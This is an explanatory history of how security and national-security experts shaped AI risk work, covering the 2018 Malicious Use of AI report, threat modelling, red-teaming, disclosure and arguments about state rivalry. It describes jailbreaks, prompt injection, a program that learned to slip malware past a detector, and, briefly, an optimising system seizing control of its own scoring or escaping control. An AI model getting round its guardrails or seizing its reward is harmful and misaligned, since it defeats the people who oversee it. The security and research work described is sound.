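# How cybersecurity and national security professionals entered the field of AI risk

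## The misuse framing and the methods security specialists brought

Most early AI risk researchers came from computer science, mathematics and philosophy, and they worried mainly about a very capable system pursuing goals its makers never intended. From about 2017, some of them also began to describe the danger as misuse, meaning harm that people do on purpose with AI systems. A 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford, set out that description at length. Hackers, security engineers, defence analysts and former intelligence officials found this problem similar to those in their own work. Those who took it up brought methods from computer security, which had decades of practice in defending systems against attackers.

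### Accidents, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay for the national security site Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) divided AI risks into misuse, accidents and structural risks. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, such as faking a voice or video to trick people into giving up passwords. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Structural risk is harder to see because it can arise even when nobody misuses the technology and nothing malfunctions. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading, this helped turn a crisis into the First World War, though historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

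Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought analysts had already done "a good job" on misuse and accidents, but they objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, the person who misused the tool or the machine that failed. For example, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

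The division also affects which experts are invited. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, people worried about accidents looked to machine learning scientists and engineers, while people worried about misuse wanted lessons from other fields, such as biotechnology, whose discoveries can be used for good or harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves wanted social scientists and historians to join for the structural questions. They did not name computer security in that passage, although their examples of misuse included automated phishing.

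*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) objects to the categories, arguing that "accident" suggests something nobody could have foreseen, when the danger is obvious and developers fail to take it seriously. Several researchers replied that people often assign blame for accidents. One of them, Steven Byrnes, wanted to keep the distinction because newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone tend to assume that somebody must want it to, even after repeated correction. That is one researcher's impression, but if it is right, misuse was easier to explain to outsiders than accidents were.

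The misuse framing also appealed to security specialists because it matched how they work. They are used to starting from an attacker who wants something, an asset worth protecting and a defence they can test, and a misuse scenario has all three. If a fraud gang clones a finance director's voice to request a payment, for example, the gang is the attacker and the company's bank account is the asset. The defence might be a rule that staff ring back on a known number, which a colleague can test by trying to talk them out of following it. An AI system that drifts away from its makers' intentions involves no such attacker, at least at first. A crisis between two frightened governments doesn't either, although defence analysts know that problem well from studying nuclear deterrence.

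### Safety and security

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other industries have long distinguished safety from security. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied this distinction to AI. Safety work aims to stop a system from harming the world around it, and mostly deals with faults and accidents. Security work aims to protect the system from attackers, who look for another route when one is blocked.

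A safety engineer can collect data on past failures, estimate how often each kind occurs and reduce the total. The engineer picks the design θ that minimises the average loss, E[L(θ, x)], over the situations x in which the system normally operates. Against an adversary the average is of little use, because the adversary chooses the situation. The engineer then has to minimise the worst loss that any available attack a can cause, max L(θ, a). Qi and colleagues write that a failure that would occur by chance once in a million times may happen every time when an attacker controls the conditions that trigger it.

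Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a more extreme version in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he co-founded that works on keeping advanced AI under control. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, the chance that a random input is bad is about one in 10²³⁰⁰. Fed a billion random inputs a second, the program would run without trouble until the end of the universe. But somebody who understands how it works may find a bad input in an afternoon.

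As a result, the two professions judge the same evidence differently. Security researchers largely dismiss a defence once a single adaptive attack gets past it, whereas a safety engineer may be content with a measure that prevents most ordinary failures. Qi and colleagues use this difference to explain a dispute over jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse. Critics say that the bomb-making advice a jailbroken chatbot gives is naive and impractical, so little harm follows. A security researcher can accept that and still count the jailbreak as a failure, because the guardrail was supposed to block the request and did not, and later models may have more dangerous things behind it. The two aims can also conflict, since training an image classifier to withstand crafted inputs often lowers its accuracy on ordinary ones.

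Misuse is both a safety problem and a security problem. It harms people in the outside world, which makes it a safety matter, but the person causing the harm is an adversary who will try to get round the guardrails. Qi and colleagues conclude that preventing malicious use requires both kinds of expertise, and they show how easily one can be neglected. In the technical report on Meta's Llama 2 language model, they counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of the five about attacks on the model. A similar gap appeared earlier in medical devices, where manufacturers already had safety rules to follow but the US Food and Drug Administration still had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to get them to consider cybersecurity. Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both ideas, which makes the distinction harder to translate.

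### Threat modelling, red-teaming and disclosure

Security specialists have used the same three methods wherever they have taken up AI, and these methods are easiest to see in ordinary software. One example is a hospital's patient portal, the website where patients log in to read their test results.

Threat modelling comes first, ideally before anyone writes code. The security consultant Adam Shostack reduces it to four questions in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024): what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. For the portal, the team would draw the login page, the web server, the database of records and the staff accounts, then list what could go wrong. A stranger might guess a password, a patient might alter the web address and open somebody else's file, or a criminal gang might lock the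 database and demand a ransom. The obvious remedy for the altered address is to have the server check on every request whether this user may see this record. To answer the last question, the team would test whether the check works.

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and by which route. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, warns against "exaggerating attention on adversaries, assets, or techniques" at the expense of the whole system.

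Red-teaming tests the defences. NIST, the US federal standards agency, defines a *red team* in its glossary as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack, so that the defenders learn what a successful attack would do and which defences work. The hospital would authorise the test and agree its scope with the testers in writing. The testers would then behave like the gang in the threat model: try the login page, telephone the help desk and pretend to be a doctor, or edit the web address to see what opens. At the end, they would report how far they got.

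Often, though, the person who finds a flaw has no contract with anyone, and the flaw is in software that thousands of hospitals use. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which covers such cases, the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, and everyone publishes after an agreed time. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has arranged such disclosures since 1988. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists the steps: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix. This order protects users, because publishing before a patch exists would show attackers how to exploit the flaw.

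A real case followed these steps in 2018. A group called Project Insecurity read the code of OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system. Anyone could get past the login on the system's portal by opening the registration page and changing the web address, according to Healthcare IT News' *OpenEMR patches security bugs that put millions of patient records at risk*. HIPAA Journal reported that the group contacted the developers on 7 July and gave them a month. SC Magazine reported that the developers released a patch on 20 July and the group published its report, which described 22 flaws, on 7 August. Each hospital then had to install the update.

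Because the code was open, Project Insecurity could test it without legal trouble. An outsider who probed a live hospital site would risk prosecution, so the US agencies CISA and NSA, with Japanese and Dutch counterparts, advise software makers to promise "safe harbour" to researchers who act in good faith, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. One round of disclosure does not uncover every flaw. SecurityWeek's *38 Vulnerabilities Found in OpenEMR Medical Software* reports that in 2026 the security firm Aisle ran an autonomous analyser over OpenEMR and found dozens more flaws, most of them missing or incorrect permission checks. The developers worked with Aisle and patched them all.

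Everybody agrees on what counts as a failure in a portal, and a programmer can usually repair it. But a language model's maker may have no precise account of what the model should refuse, and no patch that permanently closes a weakness. The methods are also less useful when testers adopt only the name. Qi and colleagues found that early red-teaming of language models seldom included the attacks that security researchers would routinely try, and they urged testers to specify their threat model.

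### The security mindset essays

Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had borrowed ideas from computer security before many security professionals entered the field. Yudkowsky's essay with the kilobyte example is the best-known case. He took the term "security mindset" from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who used it for the habit of asking how a thing could be made to fail. Yudkowsky divided it into "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them, and the deeper skill of removing the assumptions that a system's safety depends on.

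He uses passwords as an example. A programmer with ordinary paranoia encrypts the password file and hides the key, and perhaps a second key as well. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker might trick it into doing so. The deeper solution is for the computer to store only a hash of each password, which is the output of a calculation that is easy to do and impractical to reverse, and to compare hashes at login. A thief who reads the whole file still cannot log in with what it contains.

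Yudkowsky applied this to AI. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to improve itself dangerously fast overnight, he answered that nobody should have to guess the speed. He said the designers should measure improvement and have the system suspend itself if improvement passes a set limit, until a programmer has checked it. The system should also use new abilities only after an operator approves.

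Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a companion piece from the same circle, concedes that the analogy with security has a weakness, since the AI is not an adversary if all goes well. It argues that powerful optimisation produces similar failures anyway, because a system that searches hard for the highest score will find routes its designers overlooked, including seizing control of the scoring. One objection is that the training process is not itself a search for gaps in a designer's plan. Only a finished system with bad goals would look for them, so the value of the analogy depends on how readily training produces such systems.

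The essays did little to recruit security professionals. MIRI posted the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a day later. In it, Yudkowsky argued that a novel project needs experienced security professionals with high authority, including one as a co-founder, and that an outside adviser would be close to useless. He also said such talent was rare and hard for others to recognise. Working practitioners tend to be less discouraging. The Threat Modeling Manifesto lists the "Hero Threat Modeler" as an error to avoid and says that everyone can and should do threat modeling.

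The evidence is thin, but it suggests that few security practitioners had joined alignment researchers by 2023, although those researchers had used security vocabulary for years. In June 2022 a practitioner with more than twenty years in attack and defence posted *Security Mindset*, a list of lessons for alignment. One lesson described a client that spent years writing ever more elaborate filters against the latest attack on its website without fixing the underlying fault. A reviewer praised the post as one of the few attempts to bridge the two fields. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, a 2023 survey of the shared ideas, still ended with a call for more collaboration between safety researchers and security specialists. It also cites Yudkowsky's invitation, on a cryptocurrency podcast, for listeners with the deep version of the security mindset to try alignment.

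### Three roles that are easy to confuse

People who work on "AI security" can have quite different aims. Some security specialists work on AI risk and study what harm a model could do to the public, such as helping a criminal break into a hospital. Others protect AI products, and the companies and customers that use them, from daily problems such as tampered training data, the theft of private records from a model, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read and follow. The US defence research agency DARPA funded this second kind of work through its programme on defending AI against deception, while a National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems expressly excluded research on adversaries, as Qi and colleagues note.

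The two jobs overlap, and one engineer may do both in a week, but they can be told apart by whom the work protects. A filter that stops a chatbot from leaking its owner's files protects the owner, but not someone a fraudster targets with the same chatbot.

Officials who want AI for defence are another separate group, even when they voice concern about its dangers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents. He expected the United States to adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from operating "at machine speed". An official in that position sees a hostile state as a reason to build the system, and weighs safety against the risk of falling behind.

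## The 2017 Oxford workshop and the Malicious Use of AI report

In February 2017, Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin chaired a two-day workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which 36 people attended. Brundage worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre concerned with humanity's long-term prospects, and Avin at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which studies threats that could end civilisation. The workshop led to a 100-page report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which describes the event in an appendix. On 19 February, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and the participants then split into groups to discuss possible attacks and defences. The next day, a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and feasible.

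The workshop met under Chatham House rules, which forbid participants from revealing who said what, so the list of names is the best evidence of which professions shaped the discussion.

### Who came to Oxford

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced that the organisers had invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement, but only about five of the 36 participants worked mainly on computer security or cyber conflict. Ross Anderson was a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, and Ben Laurie, then at the AI company DeepMind, had long worked on open-source cryptographic software. Peter Eckersley came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Richard Harknett was a political scientist who studied conflict between states in cyberspace, and Eva Ignatuschtschenko researched cybersecurity policy at Oxford.

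By contrast, thirteen participants belonged to FHI, CSER or two similar organisations, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Three more came from the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Open Philanthropy Project, which supported work on the same risks. OpenAI sent Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. A few participants studied drones and autonomous weapons, among them Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. No participant listed a police force, army or intelligence agency as an employer.

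The security specialists were even less well represented among the report's authors. Sixteen of the 26 authors had been at the workshop, but of the five people named above, only Eckersley was an author. Ross Anderson appears in the acknowledgements. To strengthen the cybersecurity part, the organisers recruited two data scientists from the security firm Endgame, Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson, who had not attended the workshop. So people who already worked on AI risk defined the misuse framing, and they brought in security practitioners to help develop it.

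### What the report covered

Brundage and colleagues considered only cases in which somebody uses an AI system, or breaks into one, to undermine the security of others. The technology also had to exist already, at least as a research demonstration, or be plausible within five years. Avin showed the resulting division in his slides for a Cambridge lecture, *Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2018). He labelled accident risk "AI safety" and malicious use "AI security", and split each into near term and long term. He put the new report in the box for near-term malicious use and only a sad face in the box for long-term malicious use.

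This rule excluded mass unemployment, competition that leads developers to neglect safety, and wars that escalate because autonomous weapons act too fast. Brundage and colleagues called these threats real and urgent but beyond their scope. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the report, took up such cases a year later in the Lawfare essay on structural risks. Some workshop participants thought the greatest danger was the concentration of power in the few organisations that control AI, but the report covered only deliberate abuses by such organisations.

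The authors sorted the attacks into three domains:

- Digital security covers attacks on computer systems, including AI systems. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a criminal group uses machine learning to find software flaws and locks the devices of tens of millions of people for ransom.
- Physical security covers attacks with drones and other robots. In the scenario that drew most notice, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb joins the robots at a German ministry, recognises the finance minister and explodes.
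- Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked recordings. Here the attacker may be a government, and the scenario has police arrest a man because software has flagged his plans for a protest.

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to have three effects across digital, physical and political security unless defences improved. It would expand existing threats, because cheap programs would let more people carry out attacks, let them attack more often and make more targets worth attacking. It would introduce new threats, including attacks no human could perform, such as steering every drone in a swarm at once, and attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI, such as altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. It would also make typical attacks more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

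### Scale, efficacy and spear phishing

Phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to obtain money or information, most clearly illustrates the report's main argument about cost. Mass phishing sends one generic message to many people. Almost all ignore it, but it costs so little that a handful of victims make it profitable. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person's job, friends and interests. It succeeds more often, but the attacker has to choose a target, research that person's contacts and write something plausible, which takes skilled labour. Attackers have therefore had to choose between a weak attack on many people and a strong attack on a few.

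Automation largely removes that choice. Suppose a tailored message costs $100 in labour and one in ten succeeds. The attacker must make $1,000 from each success to break even. If a program can write the message for ten cents, and only one in twenty succeeds, the attacker needs just $2 from each success, so almost anybody with a bank account is worth attacking. These figures are invented, but the reasoning comes from Brundage and colleagues, who added that an attacker might no longer need to speak the victim's language.

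They had one good demonstration, a program built by researchers at the security firm ZeroFOX. It read people's Twitter posts and wrote each person a message about something they liked, with a link that could have been malicious. Filar recalled in a 2018 CyberWire podcast interview, *Three pillars of Artificial Intelligence*, that the share of people who clicked rose from 5–10% to 60–70%. He also said that the researchers had sent the messages to their friends, who may have been easier to fool than strangers. Still, the test showed that a few hours of programming could replace most of the labour of tailoring such messages.

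Brundage and colleagues wrote that they had found no documented AI-based attacks, and that all the public examples of offensive AI use came from researchers trying to improve security. They expected this to change. In a survey at the 2017 Black Hat security conference, 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year.

### What AI developers were to borrow from security

The first two of the report's four recommendations are that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and that AI researchers should take seriously that their work is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. Workshop participants had worried that officials who did not understand the technology would write bad rules, and that researchers would avoid the subject for fear of damaging their field's reputation and funding.

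The Malicious Use of AI report recommends that the AI community find fields with more mature ways of handling dual-use problems, "such as computer security", and import their best practices (Recommendation 3). It also recommends bringing more kinds of people into the discussion, including national security experts and cybersecurity researchers who had not yet taken an interest (Recommendation 4). Together, these recommendations amount to an invitation to the two professions, though the report names no agency or company to approach and sets no budget or deadline.

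The practices appear under Priority Research Area 1, "Learning from and with the Cybersecurity Community", and in an appendix of open questions.

| Practice | Proposal for AI | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Developers test their systems extensively for security flaws and safety problems | Who should run the exercises, and could they find most of the serious flaws? |
| Responsible disclosure | People who find a flaw in an AI system report it confidentially | What is the equivalent of a patch? |
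| Bounties | Companies pay outsiders who find and report flaws specific to AI | Could governments or charities pay when the maker will not? |
| Secure hardware | Chips prevent copying of models, restrict access or keep records for auditors | What would persuade manufacturers and buyers to adopt them? |
| Formal verification | Engineers prove mathematically that a system has a certain property | For which kinds of AI system is this possible? |
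| Security tools | Developers routinely run software that tests for common weaknesses | Which tools, if any, are worth building? |
| Forecasting | Friendly researchers predict how AI progress will help attackers | Would defenders prepare better as a result? |

Brundage and colleagues were more certain about red-teaming than about their other proposals. They wrote that it should be a priority for AI developers, and workshop participants considered it clearly valuable. They phrased most of the others as questions, and formal verification met substantial scepticism at the workshop because modern AI systems are so complex. The table is therefore a list of intentions, and a developer who later declined to build secure chips was not ignoring a settled recommendation.

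The questions about disclosure were particularly hard because researchers already knew that they could fool almost any image classifier with a crafted input, and they had no reliable fix. Brundage and colleagues asked whether to presume AI systems vulnerable until someone proved them secure. If so, reporting each new weakness privately might achieve little.

The hardware proposal addressed a different worry, that somebody might steal or copy a dangerous model. One idea was a chip that would release a copy of a trained model only after the original was deleted, which would keep the number of copies fixed. Secure processors cost far more than ordinary ones, and the buyer would have to trust the manufacturer not to build in a weakness. As far as the authors knew, nobody had yet developed a secure processor specifically for AI.

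### Warnings about export controls and secrecy

Brundage and colleagues also drew a lesson from computer security regulation that they thought had gone badly. Governments had tried to restrict the spread of cryptography and network security tools through export controls, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among several dozen countries on trade in arms and dual-use goods. Like cryptography, AI consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers, has a wide range of legitimate uses and can protect people as well as harm them. Brundage and colleagues feared that governments would adopt the same controls for AI by default, and advised avoiding them or using them only "very cautiously".

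The report's second warning was about publication. AI researchers usually published their methods and often their code, and the report raised the question of whether they should sometimes delay or withhold results, as security researchers do while a company fixes a flaw. It described two compromises. A company could let customers use a model over the internet without handing over the model, or a group of trusted organisations could share hacking tools to find flaws. The second idea resembles the way AI companies released models with strong hacking skills in 2026.

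The report adds in a footnote that nobody should cite misuse as an excuse for more secrecy than the danger requires, "for instance, when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness". It suggests that anyone who withholds work should state their reasons publicly, so that others can judge those reasons. This is a weak check on a company that keeps a model private, since outsiders cannot test how dangerous the model is. But the footnote shows that the problem was visible from the start. Three of the report's authors worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit.

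### The two authors from Endgame

Endgame sold software that protects computers against malware. Some of this software uses a machine learning model, trained on millions of examples, to estimate how likely a file is to be malicious, rather than comparing the file with a list of known threats. Filar and Hyrum Anderson worked on such systems and on breaking them.

With researchers at the University of Virginia, they built a program that learned to get malware past a detector. It altered a malicious file, submitted it and, if the detector caught it, tried another change. Over many rounds it learned which changes worked. Filar told CyberWire that it was like a student trying to get into a bar, first in a hat, then with a beard and finally with a fake ID. A detector that also gives a score for how suspicious a file is helps the attacker more, because the score shows each small improvement. Defenders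 can use the method to improve the detector by adding the disguised files to its training data.

This work applied adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems, to a product that customers relied on. It also gave the report an example of red-teaming that did not depend on speculation about future AI. Based on this work, Anderson recommended in an interview for SecurityWeek's *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* limiting the model's ability to affect the computer it runs on, limiting and checking the data it takes in, and probing it for blind spots before and after release. He later helped to build a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

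People outside cybersecurity also pushed for its methods. Filar told CyberWire that many of his co-authors worked on political or physical security, and that they were among the first to point out that cybersecurity already had vulnerability disclosure. He agreed that disclosure and bounties worked reasonably well and thought other fields could treat them as a roadmap, although his own had not got them "down to a science". Filar also took a small step towards Recommendation 4 by serving on a committee that was setting up an AI village, an area for talks and demonstrations, at that summer's DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas.

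### Criticism and hindsight

Filar had wanted a pragmatic report that did not read as a warning of a robot apocalypse, but the publicity was more dramatic. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, referred to a "clear and present danger" and to forecasts for the next decade, although the report looked only five years ahead. The Guardian's *Worry less about the march of the robots, more about techno panic* (2018) opened with the exploding cleaning robot and described the report as one of a series of studies warning about AI.

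Security professionals had more specific objections, which SecurityWeek collected in March 2018. Thomas Dullien, a well-known hacker then working at Google, argued that nobody can tell in advance whether research is dual-use, and that a researcher can usually choose only between useful and useless work. If he is right, reviewers will often fail to identify dangerous papers before publication. Brundage and colleagues had partly conceded this. They doubted that researchers could avoid producing work with harmful uses, and listed as an open question whether anyone could predict which capabilities people would abuse. But a program that imitates a particular person's voice, their own example of something that might be too risky to publish in full, has obvious uses in fraud.

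Steve Grobman, chief technology officer of the security firm McAfee, thought the report's emphasis on research ethics was misplaced, and wanted more effort spent on understanding how attackers could use AI and less on limiting progress. Joshua Saxe of Sophos pointed out that the report had missed attacks that use machine learning to identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Andy Patel of F-Secure doubted that AI would change the balance between attackers and defenders much. He thought attackers might use it to find countless zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, but that defenders would have the same tools.

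The five-year window closed in February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the tools that let anyone easily produce fluent, tailored messages arrived only at its end. The survey respondents who expected AI attacks within a year were probably too early, although covert use is hard to rule out. The report's broader forecast has held up better, since people did use AI agents to carry out cyberattacks in 2025 and 2026, although no known attack resembles the cleaning robot scenario. The forecast is difficult to score more exactly because Brundage and colleagues gave no rates or probabilities and said that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts.

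The Malicious Use of AI report also correctly predicted that software would rapidly get much better at finding flaws, even though the winner of a 2016 US government contest for automated hacking systems had fared poorly against human experts. In 2026, for example, an autonomous analyser found dozens of flaws in OpenEMR. Defenders ran it, much as Patel had expected. But Brundage and colleagues had also warned that small businesses, poorer states and individuals would fall behind unless somebody built the defences into the products they used.

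## Intelligence veterans and the argument from state adversaries

Two years after the Oxford workshop, a former head of research for the US intelligence agencies opened a centre in Washington to advise policymakers on AI. More intelligence and defence officials followed, and many of them treated a hostile government, or state adversary, as the attacker to plan against. That reasoning can support both taking precautions and building powerful AI sooner.

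### Jason Matheny's career

Jason Matheny worried about global catastrophe long before he held a senior intelligence post. *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, which he published in *Risk Analysis* in 2007, argued that even a small reduction in the chance of extinction could be worth its cost because so many future lives are at stake. CSET's staff profile of him lists Oxford University and the Center for Biosecurity among his early employers. He later applied his government experience to the same concern.

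The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) pays outside researchers to attempt things that US intelligence agencies cannot yet do. Matheny became its director, and the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) that he supplied to Congress describes the job as developing advanced technologies for those agencies. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy supported its launch with a $55 million grant. CSET's task was analysis, and Georgetown's *Q&A With Jason Matheny* describes the center as bridging the gulf between technology and policy.

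CSET recruited from both intelligence and AI risk research. Dewey Murdick, who later ran it, had worked with Matheny at IARPA. Helen Toner had co-written the Malicious Use of AI report, and Remco Zwetsloot had co-written the Lawfare essay on structural risk. Matheny also kept in touch with the older AI risk community. In October 2019, CSER hosted his public lecture in Cambridge on CSET's approach to AI and US national security (CSER 2019).

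In 2021 Matheny joined the White House, where, according to CSET, he was a deputy assistant to the president, the science office's deputy director for national security, and the National Security Council's coordinator for technology. In July 2022 he became head of RAND, a non-profit that does much of its research for the US government and armed forces. RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022) reports that his priorities there included making democracies more competitive and preventing technological disaster. Jeff Alstott, another IARPA veteran who had served in the White House, also went to RAND and set up a centre on technology and security. RAND later studied how attackers might steal model weights. Matheny still led RAND in April 2026, when its board elected Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, a former nuclear security official who also advises Anthropic (RAND, 2026).

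### The argument and its official version

The argument from state adversaries has five steps:

1. Advanced AI could give a state a decisive advantage, for example by breaking into a rival's networks or speeding up weapons research.
2. Rival states know this, so they will try to build such systems or steal them.
3. The government must therefore understand what the systems can do and how far its rivals have got.
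4. It must also protect the systems, and the chips that run them, from theft.
5. It may need to get there first, because a rival's lead would be worse than its own.

The atomic bomb supports the second step better than the first. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime US bomb programme, helped Moscow test its own weapon in 1949, and the American monopoly lasted only four years. Steps three and four do not need a decisive advantage, since a government has reason to study and guard any technology that matters in war. The fifth step requires much more, because the leader must be able to keep its lead, use it well and control what it has built, and the accident framing casts doubt on that control.

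The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made the fullest official statement of the argument. Congress created the commission in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was its chair, and Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair. Matheny was one of the other 13 commissioners.

In its final report (2021), the commission warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in the age of AI, and that China could overtake it within a decade. The commissioners wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's. They also asked Congress to raise spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026.

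The same report called for more testing of AI before the military relies on it, and for better defences against attacks on learning systems. The commissioners urged Washington to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. But they opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, because they saw no way to verify one and doubted that Russia or China would comply. They mostly supported precautions that would not threaten the United States' lead, and put competition first on autonomous weapons, where a precaution might have weakened that lead.

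Some commissioners also had a commercial interest in the subject. Safra Catz ran Oracle and Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, and both companies sold computing to the government. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued over the commission's closed meetings, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission was subject to open-meetings law.

### Superintelligence Strategy

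Schmidt returned to the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts. The paper starts from a stronger premise, that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task) could let one state dominate the others or could escape everyone's control.

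Even so, they reject a national race to build it. In November 2024 a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that China would try to stop such a project. If it succeeded, China would be at America's mercy, and if the Americans lost control of the system, China would suffer along with everyone else. Its leaders would therefore have reason to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on the model's training and, if those failed, by striking data centres. Washington would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese project.

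They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they suggest that governments state clearly what would provoke sabotage, build large data centres away from cities and consider inspections. They also recommend non-proliferation, which includes tracking advanced chips, much as governments track enriched uranium, to keep them from terrorists. Their third policy, competitiveness, includes securing supplies of drones and making chips at home instead of relying on Taiwan.

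So the 2025 strategy splits the fifth step in two. The United States should still compete in chips and drones, but it should not try to be the only power with superintelligence. This brings risk reduction and competition closer together than the 2021 report did, though the approach depends on each side knowing what the other is doing. Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch, but spies could easily miss a better training algorithm, which may need no new building. A state might underestimate its rival and act too late, or overestimate it and bomb a data centre unnecessarily.

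### The objection that the argument fuels a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the Malicious Use of AI report, made the best-known reply in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They warned that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race exists, because it encourages developers to neglect safety and makes it harder to cooperate with the supposed rival. American politicians made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that turned out to favour the United States.

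*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple model to show how a race to build AI adds danger. Each team has a skill level c and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and the world then avoids disaster with probability equal to the winner's s. A team can therefore improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. The danger tends to grow with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win.

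A smaller example with invented numbers shows why enmity matters. Suppose two states each value winning safely at 100 and a disaster at 0. Careful development carries a 5% risk of disaster, and hasty development carries a 20% risk. States working at the same pace are equally likely to win, but a hasty state always beats a careful one.

If each state values a safe victory by the other at 50, each can expect 0.95 × 75, or about 71, when both are careful. A state that hurries alone gets 0.80 × 100 = 80, so both are tempted to hurry. If both do, each gets 0.80 × 75 = 60, and the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 20%. But if each values the other's victory at 80, each gets 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 when both are careful, which is more than 80, so neither gains by hurrying first. Officials who persuade their government that a rival's victory would be a calamity can therefore give it a reason to hurry, even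 if they are right about the rival.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more information about the teams' capabilities raised the danger, since teams that know they are nearly level have more reason to cut precautions. This counts against the third step, that governments should find out how far their rivals have got. But their model doesn't include treaties, and governments need good intelligence to check that a rival is keeping one. Better intelligence also showed that the missile gap was a myth.

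Defenders of the argument answer that China is building advanced AI whatever Americans say about it, and that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down when development becomes dangerous. In the model, this is possible if the lead is large enough, but the leader must also use its lead for safety. Neither the five steps nor the commission's report commits it to doing so.

### Paul Nakasone and OpenAI's board

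AI companies have hired former officials for several kinds of work, and their announcements show whether a job is meant to reduce risk or to supply AI to defence. General Paul Nakasone led the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. He retired in February 2024, and OpenAI appointed him to its board that June.

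OpenAI (2024) said that Nakasone would first join the board's Safety and Security Committee, and it described protecting model weights, training computers and customer data as central to its mission. It said he would also help the company learn how AI could detect attacks on hospitals, schools and banks. OpenAI had formed the committee that May to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions for all its projects (OpenAI, 2024). The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the committee's leaders until he left it that September.

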